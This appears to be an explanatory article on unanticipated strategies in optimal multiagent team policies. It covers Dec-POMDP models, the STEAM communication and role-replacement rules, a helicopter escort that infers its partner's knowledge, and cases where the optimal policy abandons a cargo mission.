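# Unanticipated behaviours in optimal policies computed for teams of agents

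## What is an optimal team policy, and how can it surprise the people who specified it?

A team policy is a set of instructions specifying what each robot or software agent in a group does in any situation it meets. Engineers can write these instructions by hand, or they can describe the task mathematically, score its outcomes, and have a computer search for the instructions with the highest expected score. The result of this search is an optimal team policy, and it sometimes contains a strategy that nobody wrote into the description. In one simulated helicopter mission, for example, an armed escort infers what its partner knows from how the partner flies. Much of the early work on such cases came from Milind Tambe's group at the University of Southern California between 2002 and 2005, and it began as an attempt to measure how good hand-written teamwork rules were.

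### The model

The usual mathematical description is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Each agent chooses its own actions, no agent need see the whole situation, and the next state of the world depends only on the present state and on what the agents do now. Oliehoek and Amato (2016), in *A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs*, define the model by these parts:

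- a set of agents;
- a set of states *s*, the possible conditions of the world, with a probability distribution *b*₀ over the starting state;
- a set of actions for each agent (one choice per agent makes up a joint action *a*);
- transition probabilities Pr(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the chance that joint action *a* turns state *s* into state *s*′;
- a set of observations for each agent, with probabilities Pr(*o* | *a*, *s*′) for what the agents perceive after acting;
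- a reward *R*(*s*, *a*), a single number for the whole team;
- a horizon *h*, the number of steps.

No agent has a private goal, and the agents do not observe the reward while they act. Only the planner uses the reward, to evaluate outcomes.

Pynadath and Tambe (2002) call their version of the model the multiagent team decision problem (MTDP) in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, which extends a conference paper from the same year. Oliehoek and Amato call the two models "essentially equivalent". Pynadath and Tambe include the agents' beliefs in the definition and assume that every agent believes the same model, believes that its teammates believe it, and so on. This assumption matters later. They also extend the model so that agents can send messages but incur a penalty for doing so.

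Dec-Tiger, a standard test problem, illustrates these parts. Two agents stand in a hallway with two doors. A tiger is behind one door and a treasure is behind the other, and each door is equally likely to hide the tiger. At each step, an agent can open the left door, open the right door or listen. If both listen, each hears the tiger on the correct side 85 per cent of the time, but neither can tell the other what it heard. The team loses 1 for each agent that listens. It gains 20 if both open the treasure door, loses 50 if both open the tiger's door, and loses 100 if they open different doors. If one opens a door while the other listens, the team's total for that step is +9 for the treasure door or −101 for the tiger's door. Opening any door resets the problem.

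Suppose both agents listen once and then open the door away from the sound. They both hear correctly with probability 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72. But they hear different sides with probability 0.255, and then they open different doors. The expected reward of the second step is 0.7225 × 20 − 0.0225 × 50 − 0.255 × 100, or about −12.2, so the team would do better to keep listening. With three steps, the optimal policy has both agents listen twice. Each agent then opens a door only if it heard the tiger on the same side both times, and otherwise listens again. The expected total reward is about +5.2.

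An agent in this problem needs to remember more than its latest observation. If it has just heard the tiger on the left, the best action depends on what it heard the step before. A single agent with imperfect sensors could summarize its past as a belief, which is a probability for each state, and update it by Bayes' rule. A team member cannot do this, because the update requires every agent's action and observation, and it knows only its own. It also has to predict what its partner will do next, which depends on what the partner has heard. Oliehoek and Amato know of no general summary that could replace an agent's full history without sacrificing optimality.

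A policy for one agent is therefore a function from its histories of observations to actions. One can draw it as a tree that branches at each observation. (The agent's own past actions need no separate record, since a deterministic policy lets it reconstruct them.) A joint policy *π* consists of one such function per agent, and its value is the expected sum of rewards over the horizon:

*V*(*π*) = E[ *R*(*s*₀, *a*₀) + *R*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + … + *R*(*s*ₕ₋₁, *a*ₕ₋₁) | *b*₀, *π* ]

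A globally optimal policy is a joint policy with the highest value of any joint policy in the model. Several may tie, but with a finite horizon at least one of them is deterministic.

### What the designer writes and what the search adds

Oliehoek and Amato distinguish the problem designer from the problem optimizer. The designer specifies the environment, the reward, the measure of success and the information that reaches each agent. The optimizer, usually a planning program, supplies what the designer left open, above all the policies. In Dec-Tiger, the designer specifies the 85 per cent hearing accuracy and the −100 penalty, but not the rule that an agent should wait for two matching sounds. That rule follows from the numbers, and it would disappear if hearing were perfect, since one sound would be enough.

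An optimal policy's behaviour follows from the model roughly as a theorem follows from axioms, and people do not see all the consequences of what they write down. Predicting behaviour is harder with several agents. Oliehoek and Amato give the example of robots that clear trash from an office. Even if an engineer could hand-code a good solution for one robot, they write, predicting how a combination of policies would perform is "extremely challenging". The policy can therefore surprise its designers even when the program is correct and the model is exactly what they intended.

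The Dec-POMDP also gives communication no special status, so designers can easily overlook ways for agents to communicate. If one agent can mark a blackboard and another can see the mark, the two can communicate, even though the model lists only an action and an observation. The same is true of any action that changes what a teammate perceives, whether or not the designer thought of it as a message. Pynadath and Tambe separate messages from ordinary actions, but they still note that ordinary actions can work as signals.

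### Why the optimum is hard to find

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved in 2000 that finding an optimal joint policy is NEXP-complete for two or more agents and a finite horizon. NEXP is the class of problems that a computer could solve in exponential time if it could guess the answer and only had to write it down and check it. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in the class. Amato, Chowdhary and colleagues give the intuition in *Decentralized Control of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. The computer guesses a joint policy, which already takes exponential time because a policy has an entry for every history, and then computes its value.

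Real computers cannot guess, so unless a widely held conjecture about complexity is false, they need doubly exponential time in the worst case, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. With two possible observations per step, adding one step to the horizon more than squares the number of policies for each agent.

Much of this difficulty arises because the agents know different things. Pynadath and Tambe show that if sending messages carries no penalty, the agents can tell each other everything, and the problem becomes no harder than planning for one agent with imperfect sensors (PSPACE-complete). If every agent sees the full state, the problem is P-complete and can be solved in time polynomial in the number of states. Accepting a slightly worse policy does not help in general, since Oliehoek and Amato report that guaranteeing a policy within a fixed distance of the optimum is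 also NEXP-complete. These are worst-case results, and a particular problem may be far easier. But exhaustive search is unlikely to be feasible beyond very small models, and the global optimum in the helicopter mission came from such a search, in a model with two agents.

### Teamwork by rule

Builders of larger teams instead used the belief-desire-intention (BDI) approach, which Taylor, Jain and colleagues describe in *Two Decades of Multiagent Teamwork Research* as the dominant one of the mid-1990s. A BDI agent explicitly represents what it believes, wants and has committed to doing. Researchers used these notions to explain in general terms why, for example, teammates communicate and help each other, and turned the explanations into rules. Agents apply the rules as events arise, so nobody has to plan for every contingency beforehand. A reusable set of such rules, covering when to communicate,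 change roles or end a joint plan, is called a coordination architecture.

Many of these architectures are based on Cohen and Levesque's joint intentions theory, in which team members commit jointly to a goal. If one of them privately comes to believe that the goal is achieved, unachievable or irrelevant, it must bring about mutual belief in that fact, meaning that everyone believes it, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on. No program can represent this endless series, so practical systems require only that an agent privately believe that all its teammates believe the fact. Pynadath and Tambe object that the theory leaves out the cost of reaching mutual belief. In a well-known implementation by Jennings (1995), an agent announces success as soon as it knows the goal is achieved, regardless of the cost of the message.

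STEAM, short for "a Shell for TEAMwork", is more selective. Tambe (1997), in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, argued that coordination plans computed in advance are too inflexible and too specific to one task, and that agents should carry a general model of teamwork instead. Tambe's *Agent Architectures for Flexible, Practical Teamwork* (1997) lists what he had to add to joint intentions to make them work in practice: a procedure by which a team synchronizes when it takes on a goal, ways to monitor and repair the joint commitment, and a test of whether a message is worth sending. The test compares three numbers. An agent sends its message if

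*τ* · *C*ₘₜ > *C*꜀

where *τ* is the probability that the team ends the joint goal out of step (some members know it is over and others do not), *C*ₘₜ is the cost of that confusion, and *C*꜀ is the cost of the message. With a 30 per cent chance of confusion at a cost of 2, say, a message that costs 0.5 is worth sending and one that costs 0.7 is not. An agent can do this sum in constant time.

Developers can state the task itself as a team-oriented program. Nair and Tambe (2005), in *Hybrid BDI-POMDP Framework for Multiagent Teaming*, illustrate the format with helicopters that must carry cargo through enemy terrain. Such a program has three parts:

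- A hierarchy of roles. The task force divides into a scouting team and a transport team, and the scouting team divides again into one group for each of three routes.
- A hierarchy of plans. The mission consists of scouting, transport, and bringing in the remaining scouts. Scouting must end before the other two start, and clearing one route is enough. Each plan carries conditions for starting it and for ending it as achieved, unachievable or irrelevant.
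- An assignment of roles to plans, so that a given scouting group has a given route.

An interpreter, the software layer that contains the coordination rules, determines when agents communicate and how they redistribute roles after a failure. For example, a transport may have to replace a lost scout and leave its cargo behind. The program does not specify which helicopters fill which roles. More scouts make the route safer but leave fewer aircraft to carry cargo, and the program has no way to calculate the best split.

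### The optimum as a yardstick

A developer who builds a team in this way cannot tell how good its coordination is. Users of STEAM had occasionally seen agents send unnecessary messages and had treated this as an exception. Pynadath and Tambe pointed out that nobody knew whether the bad performance or the good was the exception. Nair, Tambe and colleagues raised the same question about how STEAM reorganizes a team after a member fails. Answering these questions requires knowing the best score that any team could reach in the same situation.

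The analyst models the domain, writes the rule as a policy in that model, and compares its expected reward with that of an optimal policy. Pynadath and Tambe's definition of a team suits this purpose because it requires only a common reward, not joint commitment or mutual belief. They regard these as means, so an optimal policy will bring about mutual belief only in domains where doing so increases expected reward. This is a sensible way to test a theory of teamwork, and I would say the only non-circular one, because a standard that already contained the theory's prescriptions could not be used to show that they are wasteful.

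Few of these researchers meant to deploy the policies they computed. Nair, Tambe and Marsella (2003) proposed running the team with BDI rules and using Dec-POMDPs to analyse it. This reversed the common suggestion that probabilistic models should generate a team's behaviour while BDI components monitor and explain it.

Because the global search costs so much, Pynadath and Tambe also computed a cheaper standard. They took a rule as given and let the policy depart from it only at chosen decision points. In their case the point comes when an agent first learns that the team has reached a joint goal, and the choice is to announce the fact now or never. Let Δ be the team's expected reward if the agent sends the message minus its expected reward if it stays silent, with everything else held fixed. The agent should send the message exactly when Δ is at least zero. The best policy of this restricted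 kind is locally optimal. Computing it still takes time exponential in the horizon, but far less than a search through all joint policies. (Taylor and colleagues use "locally optimal" differently, for a solution that no single agent can improve by changing its own part.)

A locally optimal policy makes the best choice in a decision the designer has already defined. It can still be unexpected, because the best choice may depend on facts that the rule ignores, such as how far a partner has yet to fly. A global search can also change the decision itself. An agent may wait, communicate later, or act to find out whether it needs to communicate at all, which is how the escort comes to watch its partner.

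A strategy in a computed policy counts as an unanticipated behaviour if the designers wrote it into neither the model nor their coordination rules, and if ruling it out lowers the expected reward of the best joint policy. The joint policy has to be re-optimised without the strategy, because deleting one agent's move while its teammates still rely on it would exaggerate the move's contribution to the reward.

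The reward test excludes accidental behaviours. A search program may break ties arbitrarily or fill in actions for histories that can never occur, and removing these oddities doesn't lower the expected reward. Neither test depends on whether anyone was surprised, so the tiger agents' strategy of waiting for two matching sounds passes both, even though most people would have guessed it. A strategy can also pass both because a number in the model is wrong, since the expected reward is calculated from the model.

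## How did an optimal policy come to infer what a teammate knew?

Pynadath and Tambe designed their helicopter mission to test whether an agent that has just achieved a joint goal should tell its teammate, given that sending a message carries a penalty. An armed escort and a lightly armed transport fly the same straight line across enemy territory. A radar unit stands somewhere on the line, but neither helicopter knows where. The escort can destroy the radar when it gets there, while the transport can only hide from it by flying very low, at half its normal speed. Once the radar is gone, the transport could climb and speed up, but it will do so only if it knows the way is clear.

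### The mission in numbers

Pynadath and Tambe start both helicopters at position 0 and put the destination ten positions away. The escort flies one position per step and loses no time when it fires. The transport flies half a position per step at low altitude and one position per step at high altitude. If it flies high while the radar still works, the enemy always destroys it. The radar is equally likely to be at any whole position from 1 to 8.

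Each helicopter sees the other's position at every step, and the escort detects the radar on reaching it. The transport can notice the radar's destruction only in the step when the escort fires. It notices with probability

λ · e^(−*D*(1 − λ))

where *D* is the distance from the transport to the radar and λ is a number from 0 to 1 that Pynadath and Tambe call the observability. At λ = 0 the transport never notices, and at λ = 1 it always does. In between, distance matters a great deal. From two positions away, the chance is 74 per cent at λ = 0.9, 38 per cent at λ = 0.7 and only 7 per cent at λ = 0.3.

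The team earns a fixed reward for each step that a helicopter spends at the destination, so arriving earlier earns more. Only the escort can send a message, and it can only report that the radar is gone. The message arrives immediately and without error. Sending it reduces the team's reward by a second number between 0 and 1.

Suppose the radar is at position 5. The escort reaches it after five steps and destroys it during the sixth, when the transport has reached position 3. If the transport then learns that the way is clear, it needs seven more steps and arrives at step 13. If it never learns this, it flies low the whole way and arrives at step 20. The escort arrives at step 10 in either case, so a message can gain the team only seven steps of the transport's reward.

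Pynadath and Tambe varied the observability and the message cost from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which gave 121 versions of the mission. For each version, they calculated the expected reward of several rules for sending the message.

### Four ways to decide about one message

Under Jennings's rule, the escort always sends the message. Pynadath and Tambe set a policy of complete silence against it.

To apply STEAM's test to the escort, Pynadath and Tambe tied the probability of miscoordination (*τ*) to the observability and *C*꜀ to the mission's true message cost. They tried a low and a medium value for the cost of miscoordination (*C*ₘₜ), and a high value did worse than both. *Towards Flexible Teamwork* argues that joint intentions require a commitment to reach mutual belief, not a message, so an agent that stays silent to save the message cost has not necessarily broken its joint intention.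 If the transport has very probably seen the explosion, silence may be the least costly way to honour the commitment.

The fourth policy is the local optimum, in which the escort compares telling now with never telling. Pynadath and Tambe proved a theorem that turns this comparison into something a program can calculate. It weighs an expected benefit against an expected cost. The program computes the benefit like this:

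1. It lists every past history of the world and of the agents' beliefs that fits what the escort now knows, and weights each by its probability.
2. For each history it runs through every possible future up to the horizon and adds up the reward from flying, once on the supposition that the escort sends the message and once on the supposition that it does not.
3. It subtracts the second total from the first and averages the differences over all the histories.

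The cost is the price of the message, averaged over the situations the team might be in. The benefit minus this cost is the Δ of the local criterion. (The theorem assumes that the agents have nothing else to tell each other once they have achieved the goal. Without that assumption, the program would have to count future message costs too.)

In the helicopter mission, the long sum simplifies enough to compute by hand. The escort sees where everything is and is unsure only whether the transport noticed. The benefit of the message is therefore the probability that the transport did not notice, times the number of steps the message would save, times the transport's reward per step.

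If messages have no cost, the escort should always send one. If every agent sees the full state, a message changes nothing, so the escort should never send one that has a cost. Jennings's rule agrees with the local optimum only if the benefit at least equals the cost in every situation in which an agent could learn that the goal has been achieved. Otherwise, the rule is not locally optimal, and so not globally optimal either.

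STEAM's inequality has the same form, which Pynadath and Tambe count in its favour, but they call it a "crude approximation" because it uses one fixed probability where the theorem uses a distribution over histories, and one fixed cost where the theorem accounts for every possible future. A developer can give STEAM a different cost of miscoordination for each joint plan, but within the plan to destroy the radar, the cost is the same whether the transport has nine positions left to fly or five.

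### What the rules lose

The table gives each rule's loss in expected reward against the local optimum, over all 121 versions of the mission.

| Rule | Largest loss | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| Jennings: always tell | 1.000 | 0.161 |
| Silence | 0.700 | 0.160 |
| STEAM, low cost of miscoordination | 0.587 | 0.063 |
| STEAM, medium cost of miscoordination | 0.587 | 0.083 |

Jennings's rule does worst when the penalty for a message is high and the transport can see for itself, because the escort then incurs a penalty of 1 for telling the transport nothing new. Silence does worst when the penalty is low and the transport sees nothing. The paper gives the transport's reward per step only as a symbol, but the figure of 0.700 helps to reconstruct it. Averaged over the eight radar positions, an immediate message saves seven steps compared with flying low all the way, so a reward of 0.1 per step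 would give exactly 0.700.

The means give every cell of the grid the same weight, but no real fleet faces every combination of observability and message cost equally often. The near-tie between always telling and never telling therefore reflects the range of costs that Pynadath and Tambe chose. The pattern across the grid is more informative. Jennings had reported experiments in which his agents wasted less effort than agents that did not announce their results. Pynadath and Tambe found that announcing beats silence over a broad range of conditions, but that silence wins over a sizeable region where message cost and observability are both high.

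STEAM mostly follows whichever of these two policies is better, so its mean loss is lower than either's. Its weakness is that in any one version of the mission the escort either always sends the message or never does, and its losses peak at the thresholds where it switches between the two. The local optimum changes gradually, because the escort's decision also depends on how far the transport still has to fly. With an observability of 0.3, a message cost of 0.6 and the reconstructed reward of 0.1 per step, the message is worth sending if the radar stood at positions 1 to 5, but not at positions 6 to 8, where the transport has too little of the journey left to make up the message cost.

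Joint intentions theory requires the team to reach mutual belief that the radar is gone. Unless the observability is 1, only a message can guarantee that belief. In many versions of the mission, the locally optimal escort sends less than one message on average, so it sometimes leaves the team without mutual belief. A team that required mutual belief in those versions would receive less reward.

Pynadath and Tambe also re-examined the superfluous messages that STEAM's users had seen in a more realistic helicopter simulation in 1997 and had blamed on an odd configuration. Their small model produced the same excess when the penalty for miscoordination was medium. The excess appeared wherever observability was low and the penalty for sending messages was high, as in the original case, so it came from the rule rather than from an odd configuration.

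### The escort that waits and watches

In all the policies so far, the escort decides once, when it learns that the radar is gone. To find the global optimum, Pynadath and Tambe ran a brute-force search without this restriction and without the assumption that a single agent was deciding about a single message.

At high observability, the search returned a policy unlike any of the rules. The escort destroys the radar, waits one more step, and then sends the message only if the transport is still flying low. The escort has no sensor that reports how the transport is flying, but it sees the transport's position at every step and remembers the previous one. In the example with the radar at position 5, the transport is at position 3 when the radar goes down. One step later, it is at position 4 if it noticed that the radar was destroyed and at 3.5 if it did not, so the escort can work out whether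 the message is needed. A transport that has to be told arrives at step 14, compared with step 13 if it had known immediately and step 20 if it had never found out.

Pynadath and Tambe describe this as a form of plan recognition, which means inferring what another agent believes or intends from what it does. Researchers usually build plan recognition into an agent, with a library of plans and a procedure for matching behaviour against them. Pynadath and Tambe point out that the mission's specification contained no such capability. *Multiagent Teamwork*, the shorter conference version, reports the same policy in one sentence and does not mention plan recognition, so the interpretation seems to have come after the result.

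The inference came from several ordinary modelling choices, each made for its own reason. The modellers let the escort see the transport's position and gave the agents perfect memory. They made the transport fly faster when it knows the way is clear, and made fast flight suicidal otherwise, so that no transport would speed up on a guess. They also assumed that both agents know the whole model, so the escort can rely on all this. Together, these choices make the transport's speed a perfect indicator of whether it knows the way is clear. Nobody had to specify the inference, because a policy can depend on anything in an agent's history of observations, and the search evaluates such policies by their expected reward like any others. The transport speeds up to arrive early, not to inform the escort, and deliberate signalling through actions needs a further step.

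The inference is also only as reliable as those choices. In the model, the transport has only one reason to speed up. If a tailwind could carry it a whole position while it flew low, the escort would sometimes wrongly conclude that the transport was informed and leave it to fly slowly to the destination.

### A simplified example

A simplified model of the mission, which is not from the paper, shows when waiting is the best choice. The agent can tell its partner at once, stay silent, or wait one step and tell only if the partner evidently doesn't know. Let *q* be the probability that the partner notices by itself. Let *c* be the penalty for sending a message, *d* the penalty for a one-step delay to a partner that has not noticed, and *L* the penalty if such a partner never finds out. With *c* = 0.5, *d* = 0.3 and *L* = 2, the expected penalties are as follows:

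| Choice | Expected cost | *q* = 0.8 | *q* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell at once | *c* | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Stay silent | (1 − *q*)*L* | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| Wait and watch | (1 − *q*)(*c* + *d*) | 0.16 | 0.64 |

With an observant partner, waiting carries less than half the penalty of the better of the other two choices, because the agent is penalised for the message and the delay only in the one case out of five where the partner missed the event. If the partner is unobservant, the agent will nearly always have to send the message anyway, so waiting mostly adds delay and telling at once is best.

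Waiting beats telling at once when *q* exceeds *d*/(*c* + *d*), which here is 0.375. It beats silence when *c* + *d* is less than *L*, that is, when sending a message late is still better than never sending it. The first condition explains why the strategy appears at high observability. It also explains why the strategy would disappear if sending a message carried no penalty, since with *c* = 0 the threshold rises to 1 and waiting saves nothing.

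The example also shows that an agent errs in both directions if it can only tell its partner at once or stay silent. Such an agent tells whenever *q* is below 0.75, so between 0.375 and 0.75 it sends messages that would often have been unnecessary if it had waited. Above 0.75 it stays silent, and occasionally the partner fails to notice when a late message would have helped. The advantage of waiting is greatest at 0.75, where the restricted agent is indifferent between its two options, and falls to zero when the partner is certain to notice.

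The ranking is the same with the mission's own numbers. With the radar at position 5, an observability of 0.9, a message cost of 0.3 and a reward of 0.1 per step, telling at once reduces the team's reward by 0.30, silence by about 0.18 and waiting by about 0.11.

### How much the discovery is worth

Pynadath and Tambe report that, over the whole grid, the global optimum earns on average only 0.011 more than the local optimum, with a standard deviation of 0.027 and a maximum of 0.120. A standard deviation more than twice the mean suggests that a minority of the versions account for most of the gain. These figures are an upper limit on the gain from watching the partner, because the local policy excludes all late messages, not only those that depend on the transport's speed.

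STEAM at its better setting falls short of the global optimum by 0.074 on average (0.063 to the local optimum and a further 0.011 from there to the global one). A developer who replaced STEAM's inequality with the locally optimal criterion would therefore recover about 85 per cent of the shortfall without any plan recognition. For a team of this kind, most of the practical improvement comes from making the known decision well, and the surprising strategy is a refinement.

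The refinement also took a lot of computing time. For each version of the mission, the program found the local optimum within 5 seconds but took more than 150 minutes to find the global one. At that rate, running the searches for the full grid in sequence would take over twelve days, even though the mission involved only two helicopters, one radar and one message. Marcotte, Wang and colleagues, who study what robots should transmit when bandwidth is limited, note that most methods that directly predict a message's effect on team reward can handle only a few agents, states and actions.

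The result can matter despite the small average, which depends on this mission's costs. In the simplified example, the saving is as large as 0.24 against a message cost of 0.5. The experiment shows that a general search can produce an inference about a teammate's knowledge from a model that does not describe such inferences, and that the inference increases reward within the model. It does not show how often this happens elsewhere. Pynadath and Tambe expected the same kind of analysis to reveal new communication policies in other domains, including models of real problems, but they had evidence from only one domain.

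They also acknowledged that an analyst must start with the rewards, the transition and observation probabilities and the competing policies, and may not have them. Another limit was that they studied a single communication decision in isolation. They expected the ranking of the rules to stay the same in missions with many decisions, and the losses of the inflexible rules to grow, but they did not test this.

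Later work supports the general point about timing. Becker and Lesser found that the standard "myopic" assumption, that an agent can communicate only at the present moment, introduces errors that can lead to poor behaviour. The local optimum rests on this same assumption. Carlin and Zilberstein (2009) add that agents under this assumption tend to communicate too much, because they don't consider that they could send the message later or that a teammate could start the exchange. Their solution has each agent reason about its teammates' beliefs both before and after a message, which builds in some of the reasoning that Pynadath and Tambe's search found by trying policies.

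## When does the best policy replace a failed teammate, and when does it give up the mission?

Replacing a failed teammate is usually a bigger sacrifice than sending it a message, because the agent that takes over leaves its own job undone. A coordination architecture therefore needs a rule for when replacement is worthwhile. *Role Allocation and Reallocation in Multiagent Teams* (Nair, Tambe and Marsella, 2003) compared two published rules with computed policies in a simulated cargo mission. The rules did worse mainly because of how they responded when the team lost its last scout. The better policy sometimes left that scout unreplaced, even though a team without scouts delivers no cargo in this mission.

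### Roles and their costs

The role-based multiagent team decision problem (RMTDP) adds a set of roles to the ordinary team model. Agents choose roles at even-numbered steps and act in them at odd-numbered steps, when each agent can perform only the actions that belong to its current role. The model divides the reward in the same way, so an analyst can separate the penalty for changing roles from the reward for flying. When a cargo helicopter becomes a scout, the penalty covers dumping its load and taking on scouting equipment.

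The alternation is a convenient way to keep the agents synchronized. By 2005 Nair and Tambe had dropped it and instead recorded each agent's current role in the state, so that one agent could change roles while the others kept flying.

Nair and colleagues prove that finding the best role-taking policy is still NEXP-complete, so writing the behaviour for each role by hand and leaving only the choice of roles to the computer doesn't make the search easier in the worst case. Their proof takes an arbitrary team problem and gives every action its own role, so that choosing a role amounts to choosing an action. The number of policies grows quickly even in tiny problems. With two roles to choose from, two possible observations and five steps, an agent has 31 possible histories and therefore 2³¹ policies. A team of three has 2⁹³ joint policies, or about 10²⁸.

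### The cargo mission

In the mission from the example of a team-oriented program, helicopters must carry cargo through enemy territory from point X to point Y before a deadline. The three routes differ in length and danger. Scouts fly ahead, and any stretch that a scout has crossed becomes safer for the helicopters behind it. The enemy may shoot a scout down, though scouts in a larger group are safer. In the 2005 version of the mission, a scout's chance of being shot down at each step is 0.1 on the longest route and 0.2 on the shortest.

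The transports wait at X until they receive a signal that a scouting group has reached Y. They can miss the signal or fail to notice that a scout has crashed. A transport that does notice a crash may become a scout, but it can't change back. The team earns more if more transports arrive and if they arrive early.

### Two rules for a lost scout

Under STEAM's rule, an agent in role *R* takes over the role *F* of a failed teammate if

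Criticality(*F*) − Criticality(*R*) > 0

where a critical role counts as 1 and any other role as 0. A role is critical if the task cannot succeed while the role goes unfilled. People specify beforehand how the roles depend on each other, and an agent can then work out criticality in time proportional to the size of the team. In the cargo mission only the last remaining scout is critical. A team with three scouts therefore ignores the first two losses and always replaces the third scout, whatever the replacement costs and however little time remains.

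The second rule comes from FC Portugal, a team in the RoboCup football competition for robots and software agents. Two of its players exchange roles if the exchange increases their combined utility. Writing *U*(*r*, *i*) for the utility of agent *i* in role *r*, players *A* and *B* swap if

*U*(*r*_B, *A*) + *U*(*r*_A, *B*) − *U*(*r*_A, *A*) − *U*(*r*_B, *B*) > 0

If *B* has failed, it has no utility in either role, and the condition reduces to *U*(*r*_B, *A*) − *U*(*r*_A, *A*) > 0. Nair and colleagues adapted this to the helicopters. A transport takes over the scouting if the reward for completing both the scouting and the transport exceeds the replacement cost plus the reward lost by having one fewer transport to carry cargo. This rule includes the replacement cost, which STEAM leaves out, but assumes that no other helicopter will fail.

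### Over-eager at the third failure

Nair and colleagues sent three scouts along one route and kept three helicopters as transports. Other divisions of the six gave similar results. In one series of trials, they held the probability of failure at 0.1 and raised the replacement cost from 0 to 20. In the other, they held the cost at 12 and raised the probability from 0 to 0.2. The helicopters followed the same rules for flying and signalling throughout, so any difference in expected reward came from the replacement decisions.

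They also tested two modified versions of STEAM. One made the best possible choice at the second failure and the other at the third, and both otherwise followed STEAM. As a benchmark they used a policy optimized over all the failures together, whose response could depend on the time and on how many helicopters had already failed.

The graphs label this benchmark's value "V_opt", but it is not the global optimum. The benchmark allows a decision only when a helicopter fails, and only about whether a designated transport steps in. A globally optimal policy could send an extra scout before any helicopter crashed, or change several roles at once. The rules may therefore fall further short of the true optimum than the graphs indicate.

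STEAM came close to the benchmark when replacement carried a small penalty or failures were rare. In other cases, the FC Portugal rule did better. Optimizing STEAM's second decision changed nothing, so ignoring the second loss was already the best response. This result applies to a team that will replace the third scout regardless, because the comparison left STEAM's third decision unchanged.

Optimizing the third decision produced a better policy than either published rule. Nair and colleagues concluded that STEAM must be "over-eager" to replace when costs and failure rates are high, even when the helicopters can no longer meet the deadline. They inferred this from expected rewards, since their graphs don't show individual decisions. The inference seems sound because STEAM always replaces at the third failure and the improved policy differs only in that response, so it can get a higher expected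 reward only by sometimes declining to replace.

### Why declining ends the mission

In Nair and colleagues' set-up, this refusal has the effect of giving up the mission, though they do not describe it that way. All three scouts were on the same route, so once the third has crashed, nobody is clearing any route. The transports have instructions to stay at X until a scouting group reaches Y, which can no longer happen, so they wait with their cargo until the deadline passes.

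The mission program that Nair and Tambe published in 2005 contains the same chain of conditions. The plan for scouting a route becomes unachievable when its scouting group has no living member. If this happens on all three routes, scouting as a whole becomes unachievable, and so does the mission. Flying without a scout cannot succeed either, because in this version the enemy always shoots down a transport over unscouted ground.

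The model has no action for abandoning the mission. Instead, the computed policy has a transport do nothing after it sees the last scout crash. An observer at X would find this hard to recognize, because transports also sit still while a scout is on its way and after a crash they failed to notice. In the 2005 version, they notice a crash with probability 0.96 to 0.98, depending on the route.

### A simplified example

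Either replacing a failed teammate or giving up the mission can be the best choice, as an example with invented numbers shows. The team has lost its last scout and has three transports left. Turning one of them into a scout subtracts 12 from the team's reward, and the new scout survives each unscouted step with probability 0.9. If it gets through, the other two transports deliver their cargo and add 20 in total. If no transport replaces the scout, the team's reward doesn't change any further.

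| Unscouted steps left | Chance of getting through | Expected earnings | Minus the cost of 12 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.73 | 14.6 | +2.6 | Replace |
| 4 | 0.66 | 13.1 | +1.1 | Replace |
| 5 | 0.59 | 11.8 | −0.2 | Give up |
| 6 | 0.53 | 10.6 | −1.4 | Give up |

With five steps left, both published rules replace the scout, STEAM because the role is critical and the FC Portugal rule because 20 exceeds 12 if nobody else fails. The best policy gives up, but a small error in the survival probability would reverse that choice. With four steps left, the best policy sends a replacement. The best response to a crash therefore depends on how far the scout had got, and neither rule's treatment of risk takes that into account.

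The rules differ more if the replacement also crashes. One of the two remaining transports could take over, but the other would then earn only 10, less than the 12 that another replacement costs. The FC Portugal rule gives up at this point, so with five steps left it loses only 0.2 on average compared with giving up at once. STEAM sends the second transport and, if that crashes too, the third, which leaves none to carry cargo. If ground that a scout has crossed stays safe, following STEAM to the end loses about 3.5 on average. This fits the experiment, where the FC Portugal rule did better than STEAM at high replacement costs.

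A deadline can make replacing a failed scout pointless even if the new scout is sure to survive. On a five-step route, the new scout needs five steps to reach Y, and the transports, which set out only after it arrives, need five more. With nine steps left, the transports cannot deliver the cargo in time, so any positive replacement cost is wasted.

The sample rewards that Nair and Tambe give in 2005 produce a similar threshold. A role change costs 10 and a crash costs 50, while a scout that reaches Y earns 5 and a transport earns 75. Working through the possible outcomes for the most dangerous route, with three transports left, no scouts and no pressing deadline, shows that replacement is worthwhile with up to five unscouted steps. It isn't worthwhile with six, even if the team allows for a second attempt. With a single transport left, replacement is never worthwhile, since a successful switch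 earns 5 and costs 10. STEAM's rule would still require the switch, and a diagram in the 2003 paper includes an outcome in which scouts have cleared a route but no transports remain to use it.

### What a wider search found

A year before the cargo experiment, Nair, Tambe and colleagues, in *R-COM-MTDP* (2002), studied a smaller mission that allowed a wider search. Their model is a forerunner of RMTDP that also includes messages. Two scouts and two transports had to travel one path with four way-points, and the transports again waited at the start until a scout reached the end. The researchers varied the replacement cost from 0 to 20 and the probability of failure from 0 to 0.18, which gave 210 combinations.

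They compared STEAM with always replacing a failed teammate, never replacing one, a locally optimal policy and a policy they called globally optimal. The last allowed any number of helicopters to change roles at any time, including before a failure. The search covered only role changes and kept the rules for flying and signalling fixed, so it did not consider every joint policy of the model.

Under the locally optimal policy, a transport that learns of a failure replaces the failed teammate if the expected gain is at least the replacement cost. The escort uses the same test to decide whether to send a message. Nair and colleagues see STEAM's two criticality values as rough approximations of the team's future reward with and without the replacement, which gives STEAM's rule some justification. But these values can only be 0 or 1, so they cannot reflect a rise in cost from 5 to 15.

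Always replacing did much worse than the other policies. STEAM usually did better than never replacing, but never replacing did better when the cost and the probability of failure were both high. This is the most direct evidence for giving up. STEAM responds only to the loss of the last scout, so the two policies behave identically until no scout is left. At those settings, a team with no scouts left must therefore have got more reward by waiting for the mission to end than by continuing to send replacements.

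Nair and colleagues also counted replacements at a failure probability of 0.18. STEAM averaged the same number at every replacement cost, whereas the locally and globally optimal policies made fewer as the cost rose. STEAM replaced too few scouts at low costs and too many at high ones, so its shortfall followed a U-shaped curve and was smallest where its number of replacements was closest to that of the optimal policies.

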